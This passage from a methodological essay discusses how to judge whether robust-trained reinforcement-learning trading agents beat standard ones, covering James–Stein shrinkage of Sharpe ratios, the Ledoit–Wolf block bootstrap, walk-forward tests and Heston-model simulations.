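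Pav also compares ways to correct for this, using simulations in which the true ratios are known. The James–Stein estimator did best across many realistic settings. It moves the winner's ratio toward the average of all the candidates, and does so more strongly when the candidates differ by little more than noise. On the S&P 500, unless the agents' errors were almost perfectly correlated, it would lower the best robust agent's ratio from 0.516 to the average of the five, 0.449, which is about 0.08 above the standard agent's.

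With the five stocks, it matters little which of the four large-radius agents is chosen, because their Sharpe ratios are all between 0.558 and 0.638. Choosing a large radius at all matters far more, but someone with only the simulator would have had no reason to do so. Choosing the robust agent with the highest simulated Sharpe ratio would have given 0.161 on real prices, against 0.231 for the standard agent. On the S&P 500, the same method would have given 0.362, against 0.367 for the standard agent. By this measure, the user would have gained nothing from robust training in either market.

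Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned ε and δ empirically, and that this choice matters more than any other in these experiments.

### Partial remedies

The experimenter could replace the correlations assumed above with evidence from the agents' own daily returns, using a version of the bootstrap that Ledoit and Wolf propose. The experimenter builds artificial histories by resampling blocks of consecutive days, keeping both agents' returns for each day paired. Drawing blocks instead of single days keeps turbulent days together.

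To choose the block length, Ledoit and Wolf fit a model to the returns and simulate at least 1,000 histories from it. The true difference is known in these simulations, so the experimenter can pick the block length whose 95% intervals contain it closest to 95% of the time.

This block bootstrap requires no new training. Resampling the agents' returns is better than resampling the market's prices, because the S&P 500 agent looks at the last 60 days and would often see sequences that cross from one block into another. The method assumes that the joint distribution of the two agents' returns does not change over time. It also draws only from the same five years, so if they contain no financial crisis, neither will any artificial history.

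Refitting the simulator at different dates would add new test data. An experimenter could fit it to the S&P 500 from 1995 to 2004, train the agents, and test them on 2005 to 2009. Adding each five-year test period to the training data and then repeating the process would give four separate tests by the end of 2024. Using all twenty years of test data instead of five lowers the standard error of one Sharpe ratio from 0.45 to 0.22. Each test also uses a different reference distribution, although the simulators share much of their data.

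The drawback is that the early simulators would have little training data. Lu and Sester trained theirs on 300-day sequences. Their training data, from 1995 to September 2018, contain only about 20 that don't overlap, and ten years of data would contain only eight. They used overlapping sequences to get enough, and note that this biases the training data. The index has a much longer record, but Lu and Sester started in 1995 because electronic trading had probably changed how prices behave. Tests on older data may therefore be a poor guide to today's market.

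A long test is also less useful if it includes the simulator's training data. The first version of Lu and colleagues' paper tested agents on the index from 1995 to 2023. A test that long has a standard error of only 0.19, but about four fifths of the period was in the simulator's training data. The revised test is noisier but a fairer measure of how the agents perform on new prices.

Experimenters can also test on more markets instead of more years. If the difference between the two agents has a correlation of 0.3 across markets, ten markets provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (2025) compared portfolio methods on ten datasets. Equal weighting had the highest Sharpe ratio in four of them, and in most datasets the differences between the paper's own method and the others were not significant. Pooling the differences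 from all the markets into one estimate would give a more powerful test than testing each market separately.

The full design of the gambling game can be reproduced only with a simulated market, where the true distribution is known. Lu and Sester did part of this when they generated prices from the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly over time, and trained two versions of their simulator on them. A statistical test easily distinguished the first version's output from the Heston prices but could not distinguish the second's. The second version received noise with the same volatility parameters as the Heston model, and those parameters would be unknown for a real market.

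An experimenter could extend this to agents by generating one Heston history, fitting a simulator to it, training both agents in the simulator, and testing them on 1,000 new Heston paths. Repeating the experiment with 100 separate histories would show how often robust training helps and by how much. In the standard Heston model, the average return is constant, so past prices do not help predict whether the market will rise or fall. An agent that profits from such predictions in the simulator must be exploiting the simulator's errors. The experiment would measure how much of that profit each agent loses on the Heston paths.

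The results would depend on how closely the invented market resembles a real one, so an experimenter should test several such markets, including one in which the average return changes after the training data end. If the return rises, the robust agent should fall further behind the standard one, as Lu and colleagues argue. If the return falls, its caution should help.
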